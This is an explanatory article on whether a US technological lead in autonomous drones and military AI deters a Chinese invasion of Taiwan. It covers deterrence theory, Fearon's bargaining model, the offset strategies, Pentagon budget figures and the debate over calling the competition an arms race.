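# Military AI arms races and whether technological superiority deters a rival

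## Deterrence, autonomous weapons and the search for a technological lead

An arms race is an unusually fast military build-up by two or more rivals in response to one another. Since the 2010s, much of the discussion of arms races has been about artificial intelligence, especially autonomous weapons, which can pick out and attack targets on their own. Governments often invest in these weapons because they believe a technological lead will keep a rival from attacking. Critics answer that the same investment can alarm the rival into striking early, or persuade the leading state's own government that a war would be short and bring few losses.

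This disagreement matters most in the Taiwan Strait. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy some 170 km off its coast, and reserves the right to take it by force. Chinese leader Xi Jinping expects his armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, to be ready to invade by 2027, though *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) treats that year as an internal benchmark, not a date for war. The United States has long left open whether it would fight for the island. It plans to acquire 200,000 low-cost drones by 2027, according to a Taiwanese news site's summary of reporting by The Economist (蕃新聞, *《經濟學人》揭台海「地獄景象」3缺口 無人機塞滿台海能讓習近平不敢開戰？*, 2026). In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a top-level headquarters for US forces (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*,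 2026). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming it up (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Would a large US force of autonomous drones make a Chinese attack on Taiwan less likely or more likely?

### Deterrence by denial, deterrence by punishment, and compellence

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect the act to fail or to bring them more harm than gain. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) recounts that Cold War theorists generally assumed a potential attacker would weigh losses against gains and hold back if the losses were greater. A defender can influence that calculation in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, for example because the defender can sink landing craft before they reach an island's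 beaches. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm afterward, whether or not the attack succeeds, for example through strikes on Chinese ports once the island has fallen.

Plans for drones around Taiwan mostly aim at denial. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Pettyjohn and Campbell of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have developed the idea in detail. Long-range air, surface and underwater drones would begin attacking about 80 km from Taiwan's coast, damaging ships and using up their defensive missiles. From 40 km to 5 km out, sea mines would slow the landing craft and channel them into the path of one-way attack drones. Short-range drones would cover the last 5 km and the beaches.

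The scheme concentrates on ships because sea transport is the weak point of an invasion. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy's amphibious ships can land 19,000 troops in a single trip; the Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy in 1944. China would therefore have to make many crossings, and any ship it lost would be unavailable for later trips. The Economist, as relayed by 蕃新聞, is more cautious, judging that drones could not guarantee that an invasion would fail but could deny China a quick victory and give US forces time to arrive.

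Pettyjohn and Campbell also think that the plan suits Taiwan better than it suits the United States. Unless American troops were already on the island, their drones would have to come from farther away, so each would be more expensive and there would be fewer of them. An American president would also have to decide to send them, whereas Taiwan would be using its drones because it was under attack. Deterrence by punishment depends even more on such decisions. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) notes that most theories of deterrence by punishment require a state to be both able and likely to carry out its threat.

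Compellence is the use of threats or force to make someone do something or stop doing something, whereas deterrence aims only to keep them from acting. China's large exercises around Taiwan are an attempt at compellence, because they are meant to pressure the government in Taipei. Both strategies can use the same equipment, so a country's stock of drones does not show which one it intends.

### How autonomous is it?

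Military AI covers any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, including intelligence analysis and supply planning. The narrower term, autonomous weapon, means a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), is almost the same, but also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can continue without the operator. Governments have not agreed on an international definition. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the American definition depends on the human's role in choosing and attacking targets, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is.

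A definition of this kind covers the Patriot air defense missile and the Navy's shipborne Close-In Weapon System, which the Pentagon fielded in the 1980s and which can detect an incoming threat and fire at it faster than any human. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, use such examples to argue that "Is it autonomous?" is the wrong question. They describe autonomy as the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends on how people use the weapon as well as on its technology. A drone with orders to find and sink any landing craft in a wide stretch of water has far more discretion than a ship's gun that fires only at missiles closing on that ship. The two raise very different worries, though both can be called autonomous. Autonomy also does not require the latest AI. Much of it relies on older methods,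 and Horowitz and Kahn see no clear use yet for large language models inside autonomous weapons.

The degree of autonomy in drones directly affects deterrence in the Taiwan Strait. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect an invasion to open with attacks on satellites and networks and jamming of navigation signals. A drone that depends on a distant pilot becomes useless when it loses its radio link. One that can navigate with its own instruments, recognize a ship by its image and rank the targets it sees can finish its mission. This autonomy makes the force hard to stop, but also leaves its owners with fewer chances to call it off.

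Analysts disagree about which software counts as a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn exclude decision-support software such as the Maven Smart System, which recommends possible targets to commanders, because people then decide whether to proceed. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that software that merges sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Horowitz and Kahn's distinction is easier to apply because it follows a real division between advising and firing, but it depends on people properly reviewing the recommendations. If officers approve them faster than they can examine them, much of the discretion has moved into the software.

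A US Department of Defense directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify whether they must exercise that judgment when the weapon fires or can do so at launch, hours earlier. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year.

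### Three offsets

American interest in autonomous weapons continues a habit, dating from the years after the Second World War, of using better technology to make up for a rival's larger numbers. This is called an offset strategy. By 1947 the United States had cut its armed forces by some 85 percent. The Soviet Union kept a far larger army, and Washington had commitments in Europe and Asia that it did not want to meet by mobilizing its own society again. In the 1950s it relied on nuclear weapons instead, and President Eisenhower's administration threatened "massive retaliation", the plainest form of deterrence by punishment. This policy was also cheap. The Diplomat's *A Tale of Two Offset Strategies* (2014) reports that the defense budget fell by 40 percent between fiscal years 1952 and 1956, although the end of the Korean War in 1953 must account for part of that.

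The threat was believable while the United States had a large lead in deliverable nuclear weapons. As the Soviet arsenal grew in the 1960s, starting a nuclear war over Europe came to mean accepting nuclear attacks on the United States. So in the 1970s Defense Secretary Harold Brown and William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, invested in precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. This second offset was meant to destroy massed Soviet armor with conventional weapons, which brought American strategy closer to denial. CNA, a US defense research organization, counts the military use of space, including GPS, among the second offset's products. The new weapons were never used in a war with the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991, but Iraq's army faced them that year and lost the ground war in 100 hours. China studied the American-led victory and used many of the same technologies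 to build forces meant to keep American aircraft carriers far from its shores.

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the third offset in November 2014. It centers on AI, autonomy and closer teamwork between people and machines, and its supporters expect the resulting lead to deter China much as earlier leads were supposed to deter the Soviet Union. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, doubted the analogy early on. He did not find it obvious that AI and autonomy would offset anything, or that the United States would keep an advantage in them.

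Later events give that doubt some weight. The earlier offsets used fewer, better weapons to counter a larger number of worse ones, but the drone plans for Taiwan themselves depend on large numbers. An engineering professor who co-chairs a Taiwanese government panel on the drone industry told The Economist that a high-intensity war might require 4 million aerial drones and 10,000 sea drones. Taiwan's government plans to buy about 208,000 coastal attack drones. The United States is short of components made outside China, and Horowitz, who worked on drone policy in the Biden administration's Pentagon, says that most of its uncrewed craft are still experimental. It is therefore far from clear that the United States leads in numbers or supply chains.

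### Why states fight at all

If one side does gain a lead, whether that prevents a war depends on what causes wars. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the standard starting point, a model that treats war as a costly gamble in the middle of a negotiation.

Take a challenger and a defender who dispute an island worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to the challenger: half of 100, minus 10. It is worth 40 to the defender for the same reason. The challenger should accept any peaceful split that gives it more than 40. The defender should accept any split that leaves it more than 40, which means giving the challenger less than 60. Every division between those two points beats war for both sides, and together these divisions make up the bargaining range. (Fearon's own example divides $100 at a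 cost of $20 each, so his range is wider.)

A challenger that already holds a share worth 45 is deterred because it would lose 5 on average by attacking. One that holds 30 would gain by attacking, so preventing an attack requires offering it more or worsening its prospects in war.

In the general case, the whole island is worth 1, *p* is the challenger's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* are the losses that fighting would inflict on the challenger and the defender, whoever wins. War is worth *p* − *a* to the challenger and 1 − *p* − *b* to the defender, so the bargaining range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is *a* + *b*, which does not depend on *p*. A new weapon that improves one side's odds therefore shifts the range without closing it. The stronger side can expect a better deal, but neither side has a reason to fight for one.

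Wars are hard to explain because, as long as fighting causes any losses, some settlement exists that both sides would have preferred. That a state expected to gain from war does not explain why it fought, since it could have gained more from a settlement that reflected the same odds of winning.

The result assumes that there is a true probability that each side would win, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake (Fearon allows Hitler as a possible exception), and that the dispute is divisible. The last assumption is difficult for Taiwan, because sovereignty looks like something a state either has or lacks. Fearon replies that most disputes have several dimensions, that states can pay each other or link one issue to another, and that domestic politics is usually the obstacle where compromise seems impossible. Powell (2006) goes further and treats indivisibility as a problem of keeping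 promises. Two states could in principle draw lots for the island at the odds a war would give them and save the cost of fighting, but the loser would have little reason to honor the draw. A compromise of sorts already exists over Taiwan, which governs itself without formally declaring independence while China maintains its claim without enforcing it.

Bargaining can break down in three ways that matter for military technology. The two sides may misjudge their strength and together demand more than there is to divide. Power may be shifting, so the side that expects to weaken cannot trust its rival to respect the current split later. Or one side may not believe the other's threat to fight.

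The island example shows how disbelief can lead to war. Suppose the challenger thinks that fighting would cost the defender 40, when the true figure is still 10. It concludes that war is worth only 10 to the defender, so it demands 90. The defender can expect 40 from a war, so it refuses and they fight, although any split between 40 and 60 would have suited both. The defender could announce its true costs, but the challenger would have little reason to believe it, because a defender with costs of 40 would say the same. Fearon argues that ignorance alone cannot explain such a war, since governments can talk to each other, but that their reasons to bluff make honest statements hard to believe.

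American threats over Taiwan face this difficulty. President Biden said repeatedly that the United States would defend the island; President Trump has been more equivocal, and on a visit to Beijing in May 2026 questioned the need for US forces to fight across the Pacific. Easton's *Crossing a Hellscape* (2026) records that the Chinese military's main media outlet has called the United States a "paper tiger", unable and unwilling to help Taiwan. Such statements are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Taming the Hegemon* finds that the PLA already expects the United States to intervene and that Xi appears to agree, so an explicit American promise would add little deterrence. However, it warns that China's civilian leaders could come to doubt American intervention more than their generals do.

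If the PLA does expect the United States to intervene, the more pressing uncertainty is what US forces could do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the US arsenal is now too depleted to deter an attack on Taiwan. Easton finds that many Chinese military experts take the drone plans seriously, and that some see them as a ploy to wear down China's will to fight. Easton judges that the Communist Party authorities find the ideas worrying but are probably not convinced that the United States has made them work.

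## Whether the United States and China are in a military AI arms race

The plans for Taiwan may already be part of an arms race if China responds to American drones with more of its own and the United States then does the same. Officials in Washington often talk as though the two countries are in one. Judging whether they are right requires a definition of an arms race and figures for both countries, but the figures are far better for one country than for the other.

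### Rivalry, growth and reaction

Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) starts from political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Under that definition, an arms race takes place between rival states of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defense policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must be growing abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons such as creating jobs.

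Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, and some consider the size of forces as well as spending. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, also included races in quality, in which rivals keep replacing their weapons with better ones without necessarily buying more. This matters for AI because new software can make a drone much more dangerous without increasing the number of drones or adding much to the budget.

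Growth also separates a race from ordinary modernization. An air force that retires old jets and spends the same money on autonomous ones is modernizing, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. It is in a race if it adds autonomous jets to its old fleet, its rival responds by doing the same, and both keep expanding.

Most competition in AI is commercial. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, from a Washington think tank, points out that the leading companies work for profit and are not building weapons, so revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. But commercial and military AI are becoming less separate. In January 2026, Hegseth issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He told officials to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release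 and to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably fit Wallace's description of rivals. The argument is about growth and who is reacting to whom.

### How fast American spending is growing

Congress gave the Pentagon a regular budget of $858.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to Forecast International's *Navigating the Post-Shutdown Defense Budget Landscape* (2026). It had already provided about $152 billion more through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. Congress had never used reconciliation for defense before 2025. The total is about $1.01 trillion. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, puts the rise over fiscal 2025 at more than 13 percent.

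The administration asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the increase at 42 percent. That growth would exceed Wallace's threshold several times over, but $350 billion of the request depended on another reconciliation bill. In November, House Armed Services Committee chairman Mike Rogers said that a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

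The committees that write the defense bills have broadly accepted the rest, about $1.1 trillion. Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) calculates that this is $91 billion more than everything enacted for 2026, an increase of about 9 percent, or perhaps 6 percent after inflation. Total American spending is therefore growing faster than Wallace's norm, and its growth over the two years together is close to the rate he associated with arms races.

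China is only part of the reason for the new US defense spending. Rogers spoke of "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created", and much of the new money would replace missiles that US forces have already fired. The United States is also not straining to pay. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its draft as the largest annual sum in US history after inflation, but only 3.22 percent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

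The drone funding request looks much more like a race at first sight. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is a Pentagon office that absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

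Much of that increase comes from relabeling existing work. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the 2027 request is the first to bring together all the department's work on unmanned systems. A fairer baseline is the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomy in fiscal 2026, the first year it listed autonomy as its own category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The 2027 request is four times that amount.

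Even that overstates the change. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down $53.6 billion of the 2027 money. About $14.4 billion would pay for defenses against drones, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and staff. The remaining $21.4 billion would buy unmanned systems ($16.9 billion) and "collaborative autonomy", the technology that lets them work together ($4.5 billion). That is about 60 percent more than the 2026 request, if the categories are at least roughly comparable. A 60 percent increase in one year is still abnormal by any scholar's threshold.

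Congress does not seem willing to fund the DAWG request. All but $1 billion of it was to come through reconciliation, and the House bill provides $1 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*. The Senate committee's bill includes an additional $3 billion, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*. In October, Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but Breaking Defense reported that the $53.6 billion was also to come through reconciliation, so Hegseth was probably asking for largely the same money.

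Either committee's figure would still give DAWG several times its 2026 funding. A rival trying to judge US intentions may also take the request as seriously as the appropriation, since Hegseth has spoken publicly of buying millions of one-way attack drones.

### What can be seen of China's build-up

Beijing has announced increases of about 7 percent in its defense budget every year since 2022. Inflation in China has been very low, so most of that is real growth. This growth is above Wallace's norm but below the threshold for a race. Its steadiness fits a long modernization program better than a sudden response to U.S. actions. But the official budget is incomplete. In its 2024 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon estimated that true spending was 40 to 90 percent higher. If the hidden part is growing at a different rate, the official trend is misleading.

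China publishes no figure for autonomy comparable to the American ones, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence. The best known is the military parade that Xi held in Beijing in September 2025, with the leaders of Russia and North Korea as guests. The New York Times' investigation *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026) opens with this parade, and Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's summary of the article (2026) notes that the aircraft on show included drones that could fly beside fighter jets in battle. A parade can show that China has designed such an aircraft, but not how many are in service or how much a drone can do once it loses contact with its operator.

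*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used public contracts from 2020 to estimate that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for American military research on AI in the same period. The figures count different things, so the difference between them means little, but they put the two countries' efforts on a broadly similar scale. A later study from the same center, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), found more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence that the buying is widespread, but it does not give an annual rate of growth, and public notices leave out secret purchases.

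The Communist Party's recommendations for China's current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), published in October 2025, call for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces and of ways to counter them. The recommendations give no funding figure for this.

Some of the evidence that would show whether the two countries are in an arms race is hard to see on either side. The American strategy has a classified annex with further projects. Software is a bigger problem, because its quality is hard to judge even for someone who knows it exists. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre said that countries can count each other's aircraft and tanks but have no good way, short of fighting, to learn whose swarm-control algorithm is better.

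### Who is reacting to whom

Some evidence suggests that each country is arming because of the other. Kania (2017) found in *Battlefield Singularity* that the PLA's early thinking about AI drew on close study of American programs, including the third offset. In its 2019 defense white paper, China complained that the United States was pursuing "absolute military superiority" and warned of a growing technological gap between the PLA and the leading militaries. On the American side, Replicator's focus on the Pacific makes it hard to imagine any target other than China.

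American work on drones that accompany fighters began before the Beijing parade, although the Times presents it as a countermove. The Air Force chose Anduril, an American weapons company, to develop the Fury drone in April 2024, well over a year before the parade. Anduril recently began producing the drone at a new factory in Ohio, and the parade may have sped the program up.

Hegseth's strategy is odd evidence for a race with China, because the unclassified text refers to an "AI arms race" and to adversaries but never mentions China. It attributes the race to "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation coming out of America's private sector", which is close to the kind of domestic cause that Wallace excluded. If American generals want AI agents mainly because American companies have just invented them, they would probably want them even if their rival were weaker.

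Other wars also contribute to the buildup. DefenseScoop reported that Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, justified the 2027 request by pointing to how drones are changing the battlefield. Those changes are visible in Ukraine. If the American and Chinese militaries both copy what works there, they will end up buying similar weapons and appear to be reacting to each other. If one country slowed down, a rival that was arming against it should slow down too, while a rival that was learning from Ukraine would continue. Neither has slowed down, so whether they are reacting to each other remains an open question.

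### Is "arms race" the wrong term?

Scharre first objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and that most of its military uses will not be weapons. Its largest effects on national power may come through the civilian economy, as those of industrial machinery did. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's rose by 7 percent. By 1900, Europe had 62 percent of the world's manufacturing and China had 6 percent. On this view, a country that used AI in its missiles but not in its factories would lose the more important economic competition.

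In 2021 he put military AI spending at 0.7 percent of the US defense budget, using the $5 billion estimate, and in the 2025 interview he put it at roughly 1 percent. The table compares several more recent figures with the total defense budget requested, enacted or proposed for the same year.

| Measure of US spending | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, fiscal 2020 | $5 billion | 0.7% |
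| Autonomy, fiscal 2026 request | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027 request | $54.6 billion | 3.6% |
| Collaborative autonomy, fiscal 2027 request | $4.5 billion | 0.3% |
| Drones and counter-drone systems, Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |

The DAWG request would have made Scharre's figure badly out of date if all that money counted as AI spending. Most of it would have gone to airframes, supply and air defense, and the part mainly for autonomy is 0.3 percent of the request. Nobody can give an exact total because the Pentagon doesn't separately list what it pays for AI inside aircraft, ships and office software, but a share of around 1 percent is still a reasonable estimate of what Congress has been willing to fund.

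A small share of the budget is weaker evidence against a race than Scharre suggests, because these weapons are cheap. According to Oliverio, the Army expects to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. The Senate committee's bill would add $2.4 billion for 15 carrier-based F-35 fighters, or $160 million each. A country could buy a huge number of drones with little effect on its total defense spending. Battleships, in contrast, were about the most expensive things a state could build, so a race between Britain and Germany to build them was bound to show up in their budgets.

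For small drones, it makes more sense to count the drones. The Pentagon intends to go from thousands to hundreds of thousands in a few years, which is clearly a build-up, but the equivalent Chinese figure is missing. "Arms race" may therefore be a reasonable description of what is happening with drones but a poor one of military AI as a whole.

Scharre prefers to call the competition over AI an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that better works out how to use technology available to both. He cites the tank and the airplane, where having the technology first mattered less than knowing how to use it. Hegseth's strategy uses the language of a race but describes much the same thing. It directs officials to treat adoption rates and the speed of each development cycle as "decisive variables", and several of its seven main projects focus on using AI rather than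 inventing it. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with engineers to try out ways of fighting with AI. Another gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models.

Scharre also keeps the phrase to describe one fear, an "arms race in speed" in which each side hands more decisions to machines because the other has done so, as high-frequency traders did in financial markets. Such a race could be dangerous even if neither side spent more money on it. He likens it to the races biologists describe between predators and prey, not to an arms race in Wallace's sense.

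American officials have been moving toward calling the competition an arms race. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, said there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was "not yet in it". Two years later Will Roper, the Air Force's chief buyer, warned of a "digital arms race with China". The Times investigation describes a contest that has spread well beyond the United States and China, with Russia, Ukraine, India, Israel and Iran all investing in military AI. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told the Times that Russia, China and the United States are building AI weapons as a deterrent, and compared the result to mutually assured destruction.

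The breadth of this activity is consistent with modernization as well as an arms race, since a dozen countries with different enemies may all be buying the same kind of equipment because a new technology is spreading. Luckey's comparison to mutually assured destruction is also weak, because that depended on each side's ability to destroy the other's society after absorbing a first strike. Drones that sink landing craft do not provide that ability.

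Another argument that the two countries are in an arms race starts from American weakness. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) interprets the war with Iran as proof that obsolescence is crippling US forces, and stresses Western dependence on a drone industry that China dominates. These points support buying drones quickly, but they don't establish that the buying would amount to a race, since a country can be behind and in a hurry without its rival having sped up.

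Chinese officials say that they do not want an arms race. In a 2021 position paper to the United Nations, Beijing urged major powers not to use AI to seek "absolute military advantage". Allen (2019), in *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, found that Chinese officials often expressed concern about an AI race, but that most of China's leaders regarded greater military use of AI as inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively. A government that thinks it is behind has good reason to urge restraint on the leader while it tries to catch up, so these warnings are poor evidence of what China is building. Some Chinese scholars have written that their own army must prepare for a coming battlefield "singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

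### Ahead in what?

Calling the competition a race also implies that one country is ahead, and people who disagree about which one are often measuring different things. The most visible contest is over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the strongest of these are still American. CEPA finds that measures of national strength in AI are mixed but on the whole favor the United States, which, for example, has twice as many AI researchers in its private sector.

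The American lead in AI is hard to keep. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, give the example of o1, OpenAI's first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson think o1's release helped by showing competitors that the idea worked. Chinese developers have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The American company Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

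The American advantage is larger in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same energy. The comparison covers only one site in each country, and neither was built to run weapons. But Hegseth's strategy treats private investment in computing as a military asset and proposes to draw on it through partnerships with the companies.

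Neither lead carries over directly to fielded weapons. A drone can recognize a landing craft using a small program on a cheap chip, and training that program depends far more on having the right pictures than on having a giant data center. The number of such drones is limited by the supply of motors, batteries, cameras and factories, where China is ahead. Frontier models and computing power matter more for other military work, such as sorting intelligence, planning campaigns and finding weaknesses in computer networks. A US headquarters might therefore plan faster than its Chinese counterpart and still run out of drones first.

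The strategy also claims that no other military can match America's "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of war. The United States spent most of those years fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. Data from these wars should help software track people and vehicles, but it is much less obvious that they would help a drone find a ship in the Taiwan Strait while an enemy is jamming the drone.

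How long each lead lasts depends on where it comes from. Arbel and Tokson argue that ideas in AI spread too quickly for anyone to win, but they acknowledge that stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines are exceptions. Leads in those technologies have lasted for decades because they depend on capital, industrial capacity and skills that people learn by working in the factory. By that reasoning, the American lead in chips and China's lead in making small drones should both outlast the American lead in models.

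### Does calling it a race make it one?

Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, further claim that the phrase may create the race it describes. Officials who believe they are in a race invest faster. The rival takes the investment as a sign of hostile intent and does the same, and each round of spending then seems to prove that the race was real all along. This argument relies on the security dilemma, which a later section examines, but adds the idea that words can trigger it.

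Many people have an interest in calling the competition with China an arms race. Arbel and Tokson collect examples of politicians and lobbyists invoking a race with China to argue against regulating AI companies, including supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, complains that excessive regulation and bureaucracy have cost the West its ability to deter China, according to the Brennan Center. Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, and Luckey's Anduril sells it drones. Hegseth wants a larger budget. They could all still be right about China, but because of these interests, the term's popularity is not evidence that it fits.

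People trying to prevent an arms race have also used the term. In a 2015 open letter, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable".

US spending on military AI has only weakly followed talk of an arms race, which is evidence against the talk driving the spending. Scharre estimates that AI's share of the US defense budget barely changed between 2020 and 2025, while the phrase "arms race" became common. In 2026 the president said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Kennedy (2026) quotes him in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, and the Pentagon wrote the race into its official strategy. The congressional committees then offered DAWG a small fraction of what it had asked for, because their members objected to using reconciliation for lasting needs and had to fund replacement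 missiles, not because they were skeptical about China.

The effect on China is harder to test. Its 2019 white paper shows that Chinese officials had noticed American ambitions, but they were responding to budgets and weapons as well as speeches, and outsiders cannot separate the effects. The American defense secretary's public promise to build millions of drones probably influences Chinese officials more than what Washington calls the contest.

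Arms-race language has plainly affected the department's rules. On the grounds that "speed wins", Hegseth's strategy sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law, and it lists testing and certification among the things that may be slowing the department down. It also directs officials to treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. That may be true in some cases, such as software that drafts supply orders, but the strategy makes it a general rule when the answer depends on the weapon and on what happens when it fails.

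Scharre warned in 2021 that belief in a race would lead armed forces to skimp on testing. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow pattern, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. But that pressure came from a funding deadline, not from a race with China or any other country.

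## The argument that a technological lead deters

American officials defend their military build-up mainly as a way to prevent a war with China. Kakutani and Zhang (2026), in *China*, a threat assessment for the Heritage Foundation, quote a reported 2025 memo in which Hegseth told the Pentagon to plan around one scenario, stopping a Chinese "fait accompli seizure of Taiwan" while also defending the American homeland. Such an invasion would succeed before outsiders could react, leaving them to accept the result or start a larger war to reverse it.

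The third offset strategy includes a theory of how to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China can put far more ships, missiles and aircraft around the island than the United States can. In this theory, if robotics and AI cancel that advantage, Chinese leaders will expect an invasion to fail and will not order one. Scharre (2026) recalls in *Losing the War of the Future*, published in Foreign Affairs, that the strategy persuaded American officials they could secure a lasting technological advantage.

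The "hellscape" plan for the Taiwan Strait applies this theory by threatening a Chinese invasion fleet with drones, ideally without ever launching them. The drones only have to threaten enough of the fleet that Chinese leaders, before ordering an invasion, expect the landing to fail. That is easier than sinking the whole fleet or winning a long war with China. Because drones are cheap and carry no crews, the defenders can accept losing thousands of them, and an American president could send them without risking many American lives.

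A technological lead can deter China only if five things are true. The lead must change the result China can expect from an attack. China must know about the lead and believe that its opponents would use it. The lead must last. China must also expect its opponents to leave it alone if it does not attack.

### What the Pentagon has delivered

Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in 2023, was the first attempt to build such a force. It was supposed to deliver thousands of drones within two years. Albon (2024), in *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator*, reported that the Pentagon had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts by August 2024. Five months later, Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, asked whether the program would survive. According to Scharre, it yielded only hundreds of systems.

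Later programs are larger. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced the winners of a contest among small-drone makers and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) describes a slower effort to buy drones that fly alongside fighters, including Anduril's Fury. Most small drones have short ranges, however, so they could help stop a landing on Taiwan only if they were already on the island when it began.

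Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) relays an announcement that US forces in the Middle East had received more than 25,000 systems during the year, for about $782 million. More than 24,000 of them were defenses against drones. The rest included about 1,300 one-way attack drones and a little over 100 sea drones, compared with the estimated 10,000 that a war over Taiwan might require.

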